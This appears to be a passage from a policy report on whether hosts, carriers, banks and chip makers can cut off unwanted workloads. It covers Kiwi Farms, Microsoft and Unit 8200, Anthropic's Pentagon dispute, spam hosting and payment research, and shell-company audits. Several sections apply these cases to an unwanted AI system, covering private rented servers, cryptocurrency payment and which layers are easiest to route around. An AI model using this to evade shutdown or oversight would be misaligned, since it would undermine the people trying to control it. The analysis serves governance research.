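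Researchers at Cambridge had been copying the forum's posts for years, so they could measure what followed. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) analysed 10.1 million posts by about 59,000 users, from 2013 to the end of 2022. It also used messages from the forum's Telegram channels, posts on its main rival, estimated visits to its six web addresses, and 11,076 tweets from the campaign.

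The forum next relied on DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor of Cloudflare, but DDoS-Guard dropped it after two days. Another protection company, DiamWall, dropped it on September 15, and the forum was completely offline from September 19 to 26. It came back, but on October 23 it was blocked by Zayo, one of about fifteen "Tier 1" carriers, the networks at the core of the internet. At least three other Tier 1 carriers also blocked the forum at times. The owner found routes through other carriers, and the forum was online again by October 30. It had been offline for about fifteen days in eight weeks.

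At the end of 2022, the forum's posts, active users and traffic were still down by about half. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had banned it in 2016, and hundreds of companies that rent out virtual servers had done so by 2019, but those earlier bans had no visible effect on its activity.

The forum mostly lost casual users. Vu and colleagues calculate that 87% of them left, while about half of the 5,159 most active users stayed and posted nearly as often as before. Both percentages probably exaggerate the effect, because they count everyone who had posted since 2013, and many of those people must have left long before Cloudflare acted. Web searches for the forum rose sevenfold, and the publicity attracted almost 1,500 newcomers, whose posts were at first more toxic than those of the old members.

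Vu and colleagues attribute the forum's recovery largely to its owner being more persistent than the campaigners. The campaign's tweets peaked at nearly 900 a day and had almost stopped within about a month, after the activist declared the forum dead. The owner had a full copy of the forum's contents. He built his own defence against attacks, moved the forum to a host that advertised its refusal to censor, and then to a hosting company he had founded. He had also publicly condemned members' crimes, which made him hard to prosecute.

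Vu and colleagues doubt that a series of court orders against individual companies would work better, unless the authorities could also arrest or deter the people who keep the site running. Each order could take months, while the companies in 2022 acted within days of one another. The researchers call the 2022 result perhaps the best anyone could expect from such an effort. They had no data on offline harassment, so they could not tell whether a forum half the size caused half the harm.

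A later episode suggests that the last gatekeepers may be more reluctant to refuse than the first. In May 2023 Harica, a Greek organisation that issues security certificates for sites on the dark web, announced that it would revoke the forum's certificates. Its staff received threats, but it postponed the decision because of a polite message pointing out that only two organisations issue such certificates. The formula $r^n$ applies the same probability of refusal to every gatekeeper, but Harica became less willing to refuse once it realised how much its refusal would matter.

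Kiwi Farms depends on the public finding it, so it lost visitors each time its address changed. An AI service with many users would have the same weakness. Someone running an AI system privately would have no visitors to lose and would not need a public address that attackers could flood.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The newspaper, which had investigated with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, said the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes and was in a data centre in the Netherlands.

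Microsoft opened a formal review on August 15, noting that its standard terms prohibit such use (Microsoft, 2025). On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, calls this a reversal of Microsoft's position a few months earlier (*Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*).

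By then Unit 8200 had probably moved the archive out of the Netherlands. It appears to have done so within days of the August article, according to the Guardian report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDFs access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud, while JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* describes the data as reportedly moved there. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli army answered the Guardian's questions, so the destination is unconfirmed.

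Moving 8,000 terabytes in a week takes a continuous connection of about 106 gigabits per second. At that speed, the one-terabyte file of a trillion-weight model would transfer in 76 seconds. Seven weeks passed between the Guardian's article and Microsoft's decision, so a customer who saw the article could have moved its data long before the decision.

Microsoft also kept its refusal narrow. Smith wrote that the decision did not affect the company's cybersecurity work for Israel, and Amnesty International notes that Microsoft still supplies the defence ministry with other products. The unit lost specific services from one provider, and it is not publicly known whether the loss impaired its surveillance.

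The case is more informative about detection. Microsoft promises not to look at customers' content, so its reviewers examined its own financial records, documents and emails. They confirmed that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its promise. A host that keeps the same promise to AI customers would see how many chips a customer uses, but might need a journalist or an informer to learn what the customer uses them for.

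### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic supplies AI models rather than hosting. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, runs Anthropic's Claude models through contractors and cloud companies. Once a model is in place, Anthropic cannot see the department's requests, change the model or shut it down, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could therefore refuse only by not agreeing to a contract, whereas Microsoft could switch off a subscription.

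In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, which had always been in the terms. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill people without human control, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law.

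On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He also said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

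Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments that depended on them up to six months. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. It had reportedly agreed with the department on a "safety layer", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo.

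The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one of the designations was illegal and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses the company disapproved of (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

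That second ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using it for Pentagon work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy from it, since Judge Lin stressed that the department may choose any AI vendor it likes.

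### What the customers lost

| Customer | Delay | Cost and lost scale | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi Farms | About 15 days offline in eight weeks | Half its posts, users and traffic, and the work of building its own defences | The forum, with half its core members |
| Unit 8200 | None visible, since it moved the data first | Moving up to 8,000 terabytes and replacing some AI services | Other Microsoft services, and probably the archive |
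| Pentagon | Hours until a rival's deal, but up to six months to replace Claude | Replacing Claude in its own and contractors' systems | Military use of AI, on terms the Pentagon preferred |

Of the three customers, Kiwi Farms had the least money and lost the most. It had a single determined owner and depended on companies that mostly wanted nothing to do with him. Unit 8200 and the Pentagon had state budgets and could choose among several large suppliers. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes voluntary refusal will restrain the most dangerous uses of AI, since many of those uses would require customers with resources comparable to a state's.

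All of the refusals brought publicity, but its effects differed. It drew newcomers to Kiwi Farms. At Microsoft, the Guardian's reporting created pressure that led to the company's decision. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon turned two contract clauses into a national argument about military AI, but the attention did not get the clauses into the contract.

### Punishing the company that refuses

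A customer that is refused can usually only take its business elsewhere, but a government can also influence whether other customers buy from the company. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic told the court that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 alone if the full set of restrictions took effect, which is at least twenty times the contract's annual value.

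Much of that loss would have come from customers who had no dispute with Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Hegseth's ban also threatened Anthropic's access to computers. Read literally, it would have stopped Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell to the military, from renting servers to Anthropic. Judge Lin found that Hegseth had no legal authority for such a boycott. But the attempt shows that a state can press hosts to cut off a company that has refused the state's demands.

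The appeals court had declined to suspend the designation in April, while the United States was at war. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI. Other companies may take that risk more seriously. Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes American firms to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The technology trade association CCIA similarly warns of uncertainty for government contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

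Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), who defends the government, accepts that a company may criticise it and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier embedded in military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because elected officials answer to the public for the conduct of war and companies do not. This is a serious objection to any check that relies on private gatekeepers. It is stronger against a supplier that could disable a system during an operation than against Anthropic, which could not do so and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

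### Can a failed refusal still change norms?

People who defend voluntary refusal often argue that its main effect is on other companies. Suppose that twenty hosts each refuse a workload with probability 0.9. The chance that all of them refuse is 12%. If one host always refuses, that chance rises only to about 14%. If its example raises the probability to 0.99 for each of the twenty, the chance that all refuse rises to 82%.

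Kiwi Farms offers some support for this. DDoS-Guard and DiamWall both said policing content was not their job, yet both dropped the forum within two weeks of Cloudflare doing so. Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity would also have favoured following Cloudflare. But activists were pressing the whole industry, so it is hard to say how much Cloudflare's example added. The effect also wore off, and in late October enough carriers were still willing to carry the forum to keep it online.

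Amnesty International described Microsoft's decision as a moment of reckoning for other companies that supply the Israeli military. Amazon, the company most directly concerned, has not said publicly whether it would accept the archive. Anthropic's stand won more visible support within the industry when employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the appeals court. OpenAI's deal included a "safety layer", perhaps because Anthropic's objections had made it awkward for a rival to offer no safeguards.

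But the punishment in this dispute may have made companies that depend on the government less likely to refuse. In January 2026 Hegseth had instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so a developer that wants military business now knows both the required terms and the possible penalty for rejecting them.

Anthropic kept some bargaining power. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's new model with unusual hacking ability. The government still wanted a product it could not easily get elsewhere. A company that rents out standard Nvidia chips has much less bargaining power, because its customer can run the same model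 on another company's machines.

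## Criminal hosting and spam: why cutting off hosts failed and cutting off banks worked

Some hosting companies make their living from customers whom others refuse. They offer *bulletproof hosting*, which means they knowingly rent servers to criminals and advertise a promise to ignore complaints, subpoenas and court orders. These companies are examples of the willing hosts in the weakest-link argument.

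Network companies and governments have been cutting off criminal hosts since at least 2008, but the effects have mostly been short-lived. Brand owners who targeted the spammers' banks had more success, although the spammers had just as much reason to resist.

### What a bulletproof host needs

A bulletproof host has suppliers of its own. It needs a carrier to connect it to the rest of the internet, and it needs addresses and a network number from internet registries so that other networks can route traffic to it. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), a guide for network operators by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in five other countries, reports that these hosts increasingly rent machines from ordinary data centres and cloud companies and resell them. The machines' owner may not know who the final customer is.

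Any of these suppliers could refuse to serve a criminal host, but the host can often replace them quickly. A registry issues a new network number within two to five business days. The host then moves its addresses to the new number, so blocks on the old one no longer stop its traffic. Criminals also spread their servers over many networks, so an operator that blocks a whole network mostly cuts off innocent customers.

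### McColo

McColo, a hosting company in California, rented servers to people who controlled botnets (networks of hijacked computers). According to *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009), botnets run from McColo sent more than 75% of the world's spam.

Complaints to the host McColo achieved nothing. On November 11, 2008, its two carriers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, cut it off after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation. Spam fell immediately, by 70% according to Google's *2008* (2009) and by about 60% according to *Another one bytes the dust* by Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources. Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thinks the low estimates came from companies whose blocklists already stopped most botnet spam and who counted only the spam that got through.

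Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, confirmed the drop at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the disconnection, some of these customers' mail systems rejected as many as 900,000 messages a day to addresses that did not exist. Afterwards they rejected about 50,000.

On November 15 McColo found a reseller that connected it to another carrier, Telia. Telia cancelled the connection within hours, but by then the botnets had begun sending spam again.

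Spam started to rise again after two weeks. By the second half of March 2009 it was back at its old level, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009). If the volume fell by 70%, stayed there for two weeks and then climbed steadily until late March, disconnecting McColo prevented about seven weeks' worth of spam. That is a good result for decisions by two companies, but the spammers soon resumed elsewhere. Many of McColo's control servers had moved there from Intercage, another American host, which went offline in autumn 2008, and some were already moving to Russia when Spamhaus wrote about them.

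Later disconnections achieved much less. Spam recovered in less than a month after the host 3FN went offline in 2009, and in two days after Real Host did, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). These hosts may have mattered less than McColo. But Google had also seen signs that spammers were building sturdier botnets, or running them below capacity to avoid drawing attention to a new host. This resembles the warning from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that imperfect control selects for evasion, although here it was people who adapted.

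Defenders then attacked the botnets directly, including Mega-D, which had infected more than 250,000 computers. Spam fell by 12% between the last quarter of 2009 and the first quarter of 2010, but it was still 6% higher than a year earlier, when it was recovering from McColo's disconnection. Google concluded that spammers who lost one botnet bought or rented another.

### Sanctions on hosts

In 2025 several governments imposed sanctions on bulletproof hosts. American sanctions freeze a host's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. Foreign companies that deal with it also risk penalties. Carriers, banks and data centres that fear American law therefore have a strong reason to refuse to serve it.

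On February 11, 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had served the ransomware group LockBit. LockBit had extorted more than $120 million from thousands of victims (Associated Press, 2025). Dutch police then seized 127 of Zservers' servers (Paganini, 2025). The company had its headquarters in Siberia, out of reach of Western police, but it kept those servers in the Netherlands, where police were willing to act.

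Aeza Group, a host in St Petersburg, was harder to stop. Its customers included ransomware gangs and the makers of password-stealing software, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*. Russian police had already arrested two of its three owners, but for hosting a Russian drug market rather than attacks on foreigners. The third owner ran the company in their absence.

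The United States sanctioned Aeza and a British front company on July 1, 2025. The cybersecurity news site The Record reported that Aeza then changed its name and built new infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it kept operating through a new British front company, Hypercore, and gained a new director and sister companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan. The American and British governments sanctioned Hypercore on November 19. The American notice in the Federal Register (2025) also lists the Serbian company, Smart Digital Ideas, for supporting Aeza.

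The two governments took twenty weeks to impose sanctions on a replacement for a British company, but anyone can usually register a British company online within a day or two. Stark Industries, a host that the European Union sanctioned in May 2025, also kept operating by transferring its assets to companies with new names.

Also on November 19, the United States, Britain and Australia announced coordinated sanctions on the Russian host Media Land (Cyprus Mail, *US, UK and Australia sanction Russian cyber firms over ransomware links*, 2025). The US Treasury also sanctioned three of the company's leaders and three sister companies. The Australian Federal Police (2025) said that Media Land's operators had served criminals for ten years. Britain's National Crime Agency predicted in *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025) that the sanctions would make it harder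 for criminals to plan attacks and profit from them. Aeza's quick return is a reason to doubt that the effect will last unless governments sanction each new front company.

CISA and its partners published their guide on the same day. It recommends that internet providers check new customers' identity and bank details, for example by having them make a one-cent payment. It also recommends having customers *send* the provider a verification code, because bulletproof hosts often use phone numbers and email addresses that can only receive messages.

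The guide also suggests that providers agree on a code of conduct and write it into their contracts for exchanging traffic. They might block a bad range of addresses for 90 days, then ask the responsible network whether it has removed the criminals, and repeat the block if it has not. But the guide is voluntary, and a network that profits from bulletproof hosts has little reason to agree to such a code.

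### Following a purchase from the email to the bank

Spammers who sell goods need more than a host. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) studied emails advertising medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software to find which of the services behind spam would be hardest to replace.

One of these emails, an advertisement for Viagra, came from the Grum botnet in October 2010. Its link led to a web address that a Russian company had registered nine days earlier. A machine in China directed visitors to the shop, which ran on a machine in Brazil, and the payment page was in Turkey. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days after the researchers placed an order, a package arrived from Chennai, India.

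To trace such chains in bulk, the researchers collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam. They wrote programs that visited the advertised sites, recorded which companies supported each one, and grouped pages with similar text. The goods in the study were for sale at 69,002 web domains, which all belonged to just 45 sales programmes. Each programme ran the shops, took the payments and shipped the goods, while independent spammers brought in customers for a commission of 30% to 50%.

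A website does not show which bank takes its customers' money, so the researchers had to place orders to find out. They attempted 120, each with a different prepaid Visa card, and the card issuer showed them which bank had requested the money. Seventy-six orders got as far as a bank's authorisation, and these involved only 13 banks. Three of the banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

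The table compares the three services, with market shares weighted by the volume of spam.

| Service | Largest supplier's share | Alternatives in 2011 | Replacing a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | Almost 40% | About 900 accredited registrars | Minutes, often for under $1 |
| Web hosting | Just over 10% | Thousands of hosts and millions of hijacked computers | On demand, from about $30 a month |
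| Banking | Over 60% | A small set of banks that accept risky sellers | Days or weeks, and often the loss of withheld revenue |

Domain registration was also quite concentrated, with one Russian registrar handling many of the spam domains. But if defenders had persuaded it to suspend them, spammers could have registered new ones elsewhere the same day. The number of suppliers a target uses now is therefore a poor guide to how many would have to refuse it.

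Replacing a bank takes longer because the bank shares the seller's risk. If a customer disputes a charge and the seller has disappeared, the bank has to refund the money. So the bank investigates new sellers, and the process usually also involves the card network and a payment processor. Levchenko and colleagues looked for middlemen who could open an account faster, but found none that promised one in less than five days. Banks also commonly hold back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller caught breaking the rules can lose all of the withheld money.

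The 95% figure covers only three kinds of goods, which made up 38% of the links in the sample, so it doesn't apply to spam that spreads viruses or steals passwords. To calculate it, the researchers assumed that every site in a sales programme used the same bank, which was true of their own purchases with two exceptions.

They kept buying from the major programmes for another four months. Many of the programmes switched banks during that time, but nearly always to another of the 13. Only one new bank appeared, so the supply of willing banks seems to have been small.

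### What happened when the card networks acted

Levchenko and colleagues had suggested that American banks refuse card payments to the few foreign banks that served spammers. Brand owners instead worked through the card networks. A software or drug company would buy a fake version of its own product and report the seller to Visa or Mastercard. The card network identified the seller's bank and told it to fix the problem or face a fine. In June 2011 Visa raised its fines and required banks that took on new online pharmacies to have $100 million in capital. A bank that kept breaking the rules could lose the right to serve any merchants.

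For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues tried over two years to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 software programmes, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints against particular bank accounts. With few exceptions, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

Sellers also stop using accounts for ordinary reasons, so the researchers compared accounts that had drawn complaints with those that had not. The table shows what happened at the next purchase after an account went out of use.

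| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks. But pharmacies that drew complaints were no more likely to stop selling than those that didn't. Only software sellers often stopped, and that result is based on six accounts out of sixteen.

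The software sellers' own messages support it, however. In late November 2011 one programme told its spammers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank. A forum member declared that the sun was setting on the trade, and a week later wrote that all the software programmes had closed. A large software company had complained about every programme and pursued each new account that the sellers opened. A bank that accepted one of these sellers could expect a complaint within weeks, so even banks that specialised in risky customers had no reason to accept them.

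Two software programmes survived by removing that company's products from their shops. They kept selling pirated copies of other companies' software. Only a brand's owner could complain about such sales, and the other owners had not organised.

The pharmacies faced a less thorough campaign, had a more profitable business, and found more ways to adapt. Some called customers or demanded identity documents to screen out undercover buyers. This also put off real customers, and one spammer reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Others replaced brand-name drugs with generic ones to avoid trademark complaints. In 2010 close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct code for medicines, but by mid-2012 nearly 70% carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

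These tricks kept many pharmacies open, but a seller forced to change banks often forfeited more than $1 million in withheld revenue, and one spammer wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm". The undercover purchase that started the process cost a few tens of dollars.

The study used only Visa cards for its purchases, and some sellers may have refused orders because they recognised the researchers, not because they had lost their banks. McCoy and colleagues also didn't measure whether people received less spam. Their evidence is strong that complaints closed bank accounts, good that complaints ruined the trade in pirated software, and mixed on whether they did the same to pharmacies.

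### The layer with the fewest and slowest substitutes

These results suggest that anyone who wants to stop an unwanted workload should cut off the service that has the fewest substitutes and takes longest to replace. To test this rule, researchers can list the services a target needs before anyone acts, count the suppliers willing to provide each one, and estimate how long a switch would take. If the rule is right, losing the service that is hardest to replace by these measures will put the target out of action for longer than losing any other.

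The earlier formula for the share of time a system runs, $U/(U+D)$, shows how much the speed of replacement matters. Here $U$ is how long a seller keeps a supplier and $D$ is how long it takes to find another. A seller that keeps each host for thirty days and replaces it in one day is open 97% of the time. If it also keeps each bank for thirty days but needs three weeks to find another, it can take payments only 59% of the time. A seller can protect itself by opening accounts at several banks in advance, as the pharmacy programme 33Drugs did, but each account costs money.

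Spam took four months to recover from the loss of one host, McColo, while sellers could replace a bank in weeks. The delay came from the hijacked computers rather than from renting new servers. These computers were still trying to contact McColo's addresses, which is why they started sending spam again when it was briefly reconnected. Spamhaus expected the gangs to have to infect many new computers with software that used other addresses. Once spammers had prepared for losing a host, disconnecting one interrupted them for only weeks or days. The slowest layer to replace can therefore change after each attempt, so defenders have to identify it again.

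Cutting off a layer also works only if the target depends on it. The card companies' ban did not visibly hurt Kiwi Farms, because the forum did not depend on selling to the public by card. Services that attack websites for a fee need paying customers, and Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that undermining their payments could limit them too.

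### Which layer that is for AI

The table applies the rule to an AI system when someone already has a copy and wants to run it. The replacement times are rough estimates based on the cases so far.

| Layer | Number of suppliers | Time to replace one | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 323 known providers, plus private machines | Hours to days | Too many substitutes |
| Core network carriers | About 15 | Days | A private system needs little traffic and no public address |
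| Card networks | Two large ones | Weeks or longer | Matters only if the system sells to the public |
| Makers of AI chips | Five main ones | Months to years | Does not affect chips already installed |

Chip makers come closest to the position that Visa and Mastercard held over the spammers' banks, and their leverage is greatest over a system that needs more and more computing power. For a single copy on two rented servers, no layer in the table has both few substitutes and slow replacement, so under the rule, refusal at any layer should do little more than delay it.

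Payment deserves more attention when the unwanted system earns its money from the public. Someone who sells fake investment advice or AI-generated sexual images has to collect small sums from thousands of people, most of whom want to pay by card. Investigators could buy from such a service, as Levchenko and colleagues did, and trace its bank without knowing where the model runs. They would have to follow up each new account the seller opened, because the pharmacies survived a campaign that didn't follow up new accounts.

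### Where cryptocurrency weakens the payment route

McCoy and colleagues reported in 2012 that some software sellers had tried Bitcoin after losing their banks, but it had not worked. Ordinary shoppers did not know how to use it, and they could buy from a competitor that still accepted cards. But *Traveling the Silk Road* (Christin, 2012) documented more than 24,400 items for sale on Silk Road, an anonymous market that used Bitcoin as its currency. Silk Road's customers wanted goods that shops accepting cards would not sell, so they had a reason to learn to use Bitcoin.

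Ransomware gangs usually demand payment in cryptocurrency, which victims may have to learn to use, so losing a card account is no threat to the gangs. This helps explain why governments have gone back to pursuing the gangs' hosts, even though hosts are easy to replace.

Someone who rents servers for an unwanted AI system is more like a Silk Road customer than a shopper looking for cheap software. Only one payer has to be willing to use cryptocurrency, and that payer is probably good with computers. Peer-to-peer marketplaces such as Akash and Golem already accept it, so a customer can rent a machine there without a bank.

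But the host still has to pay its bills in ordinary money, and they grow with its size. Electricity for two servers costs about $14,000 a year at eight cents per kilowatt-hour, which is easy to hide in a small company's accounts. Electricity for the 160,000 chips needed to run 10,000 copies of a trillion-weight model would cost about $140 million a year, and a host that earned only cryptocurrency would have to exchange a large amount of it for ordinary money to pay the power company.

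## Tests that asked gatekeepers to break their own rules

The chance that every host refuses a workload depends on how reliably each one refuses, but companies rarely publish how often they accept customers they should have turned away. Researchers have measured this in two other industries by posing as customers. One team asked firms to set up anonymous companies, and another ordered DNA from a deadly virus.

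### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company has no business of its own, but it can own property and open a bank account. Most are harmless, but criminals use them because police who trace money to a shell company may be unable to find out who controls it. International rules require governments to be able to identify the real owner. Few company registries recorded that information, so in practice the rules depended on the firms that set up companies, which are supposed to ask customers for proof of identity.

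In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms do ask for identity documents. Around 2011 they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, posing as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. Each consultant asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed, but the researchers never bought a company.

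The researchers assigned versions of the email at random, so any difference in the replies beyond chance came from the wording. In the neutral version, the sender was a consultant living in a country with little corruption, such as Sweden. In the corruption version, the sender was from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, the sender was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the rules or the penalties for breaking them, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

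A firm complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of a passport or similar document, and partly if it asked for weaker proof. The table shows what share of emails led to each outcome. The researchers ran a separate experiment on 1,722 American firms.

| Email | No identification needed | Weaker proof | Certified proof | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International: neutral | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
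| International: corruption | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| International: terrorism | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| International: mentions the rules | 9.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| International: mentions penalties | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| International: offers extra money | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| US: neutral | 11.1% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 12.8% | 72.6% |
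| US: terrorism | 5.7% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 9.0% | 82.2% |
| US: mentions the tax authority | 7.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 9.8% | 79.9% |

Across both experiments, 22% of the replies asked for no identification. Silence might have been a polite way to refuse a suspicious customer, so the researchers later sent the silent firms a harmless email asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that as well, so most of the silence had nothing to do with caution.

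The rules call for a "risk-based approach", under which firms should check riskier customers more closely. Signs of corruption made firms less likely to reply, but no less likely to offer an anonymous company. Signs of terrorism reduced such offers by more than a third internationally and by about half in the United States. Firms still made an offer in response to about one in eighteen emails from apparent terrorist financiers.

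Telling firms about the international rules changed little, so ignorance was not the main problem. Mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, cut offers from American firms by about a third. Firms seem to worry more about a national agency that can audit them than about an international body that cannot. However, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) found in *Anonymous shell companies* that firms in tax havens responded to mentions of international law.

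The evidence that bribes work is mixed, although Findley and colleagues conclude that they do. Firms that were offered extra money asked for certified documents less often. But they also offered anonymous companies slightly less often, a difference that chance could explain.

### Rich countries did worse than tax havens

The researchers also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to approach before one offered an anonymous company. The count was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich ones. Kenya was the only country where such an offer was easier to get than from American incorporation services. The Cayman Islands, Jersey and the Bahamas were among eight places where no firm made one.

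Poor countries did better than rich ones, so the cost of checking customers cannot explain the failure, which Findley and colleagues attribute to unwillingness. The United States had helped to write the rules but did not license the firms that set up companies, while several countries that regulated these firms had almost perfect records.

This complicates Nussbaum's prediction that AI, like offshore finance, will move to permissive countries. A customer who wants to be asked few questions may do best in a large, rich country with many small providers and no licensing. The American market for AI chips also has many small providers and no licensing.

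### The Financial Action Task Force

The rules come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which a small group of governments founded in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. It has a staff of 65 in Paris, according to Lawfare's review of a book about FATF. FATF cannot fine a bank or close a firm, so it works through its members and a wider network of more than 200 jurisdictions and observers.

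About once a decade, experts from other countries and international organisations review each country's laws, visit the country and write a report. FATF's members debate the report, publish it and decide whether to put the country on a public list. For years critics said that these reviews rewarded good laws, whether or not anyone enforced them. FATF has since begun a new round, starting with Belgium and Malaysia, that gives more weight to results (FATF, 2025).

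Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on FATF's "black list". FATF tells other countries to restrict financial dealings with the first two, but asks only for closer checks on Myanmar. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to fix their weaknesses by a deadline. FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, says FATF asks banks not to cut off whole classes of customers in those countries. Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026* (2026) lists 22 grey-list entries after the June 2026 meeting, and FATF removed four of them in October.

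Laws have become stricter since FATF began. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared financial secrecy laws in 61 jurisdictions. By 2015 even the weakest jurisdictions had stricter laws than most of the best had in 1990. Tax havens, which had faced the most pressure, had overtaken many of the rich countries that pressed them.

Researchers disagree about how the lists contribute. The political scientist Julia Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that banks and investors pull back from listed countries, which pushes governments to reform. In *The Bankers' Blacklist*, she adds that local banks then lobby for stricter laws. She estimated that listing reduced a country's cross-border bank liabilities, roughly what its banks owe abroad, by about 14%.

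Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, doubt that markets react this way. Morse's main calculation included only ten listed countries because of missing data. When Case-Ruchala and Nance later repeated it with all 47, the drop shrank to about 2%, which could easily be chance. Banks buy detailed reports on individual customers, which give them better information than the lists do. Governments may still change their laws because they *believe* listing will hurt them.

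### A decade of new laws

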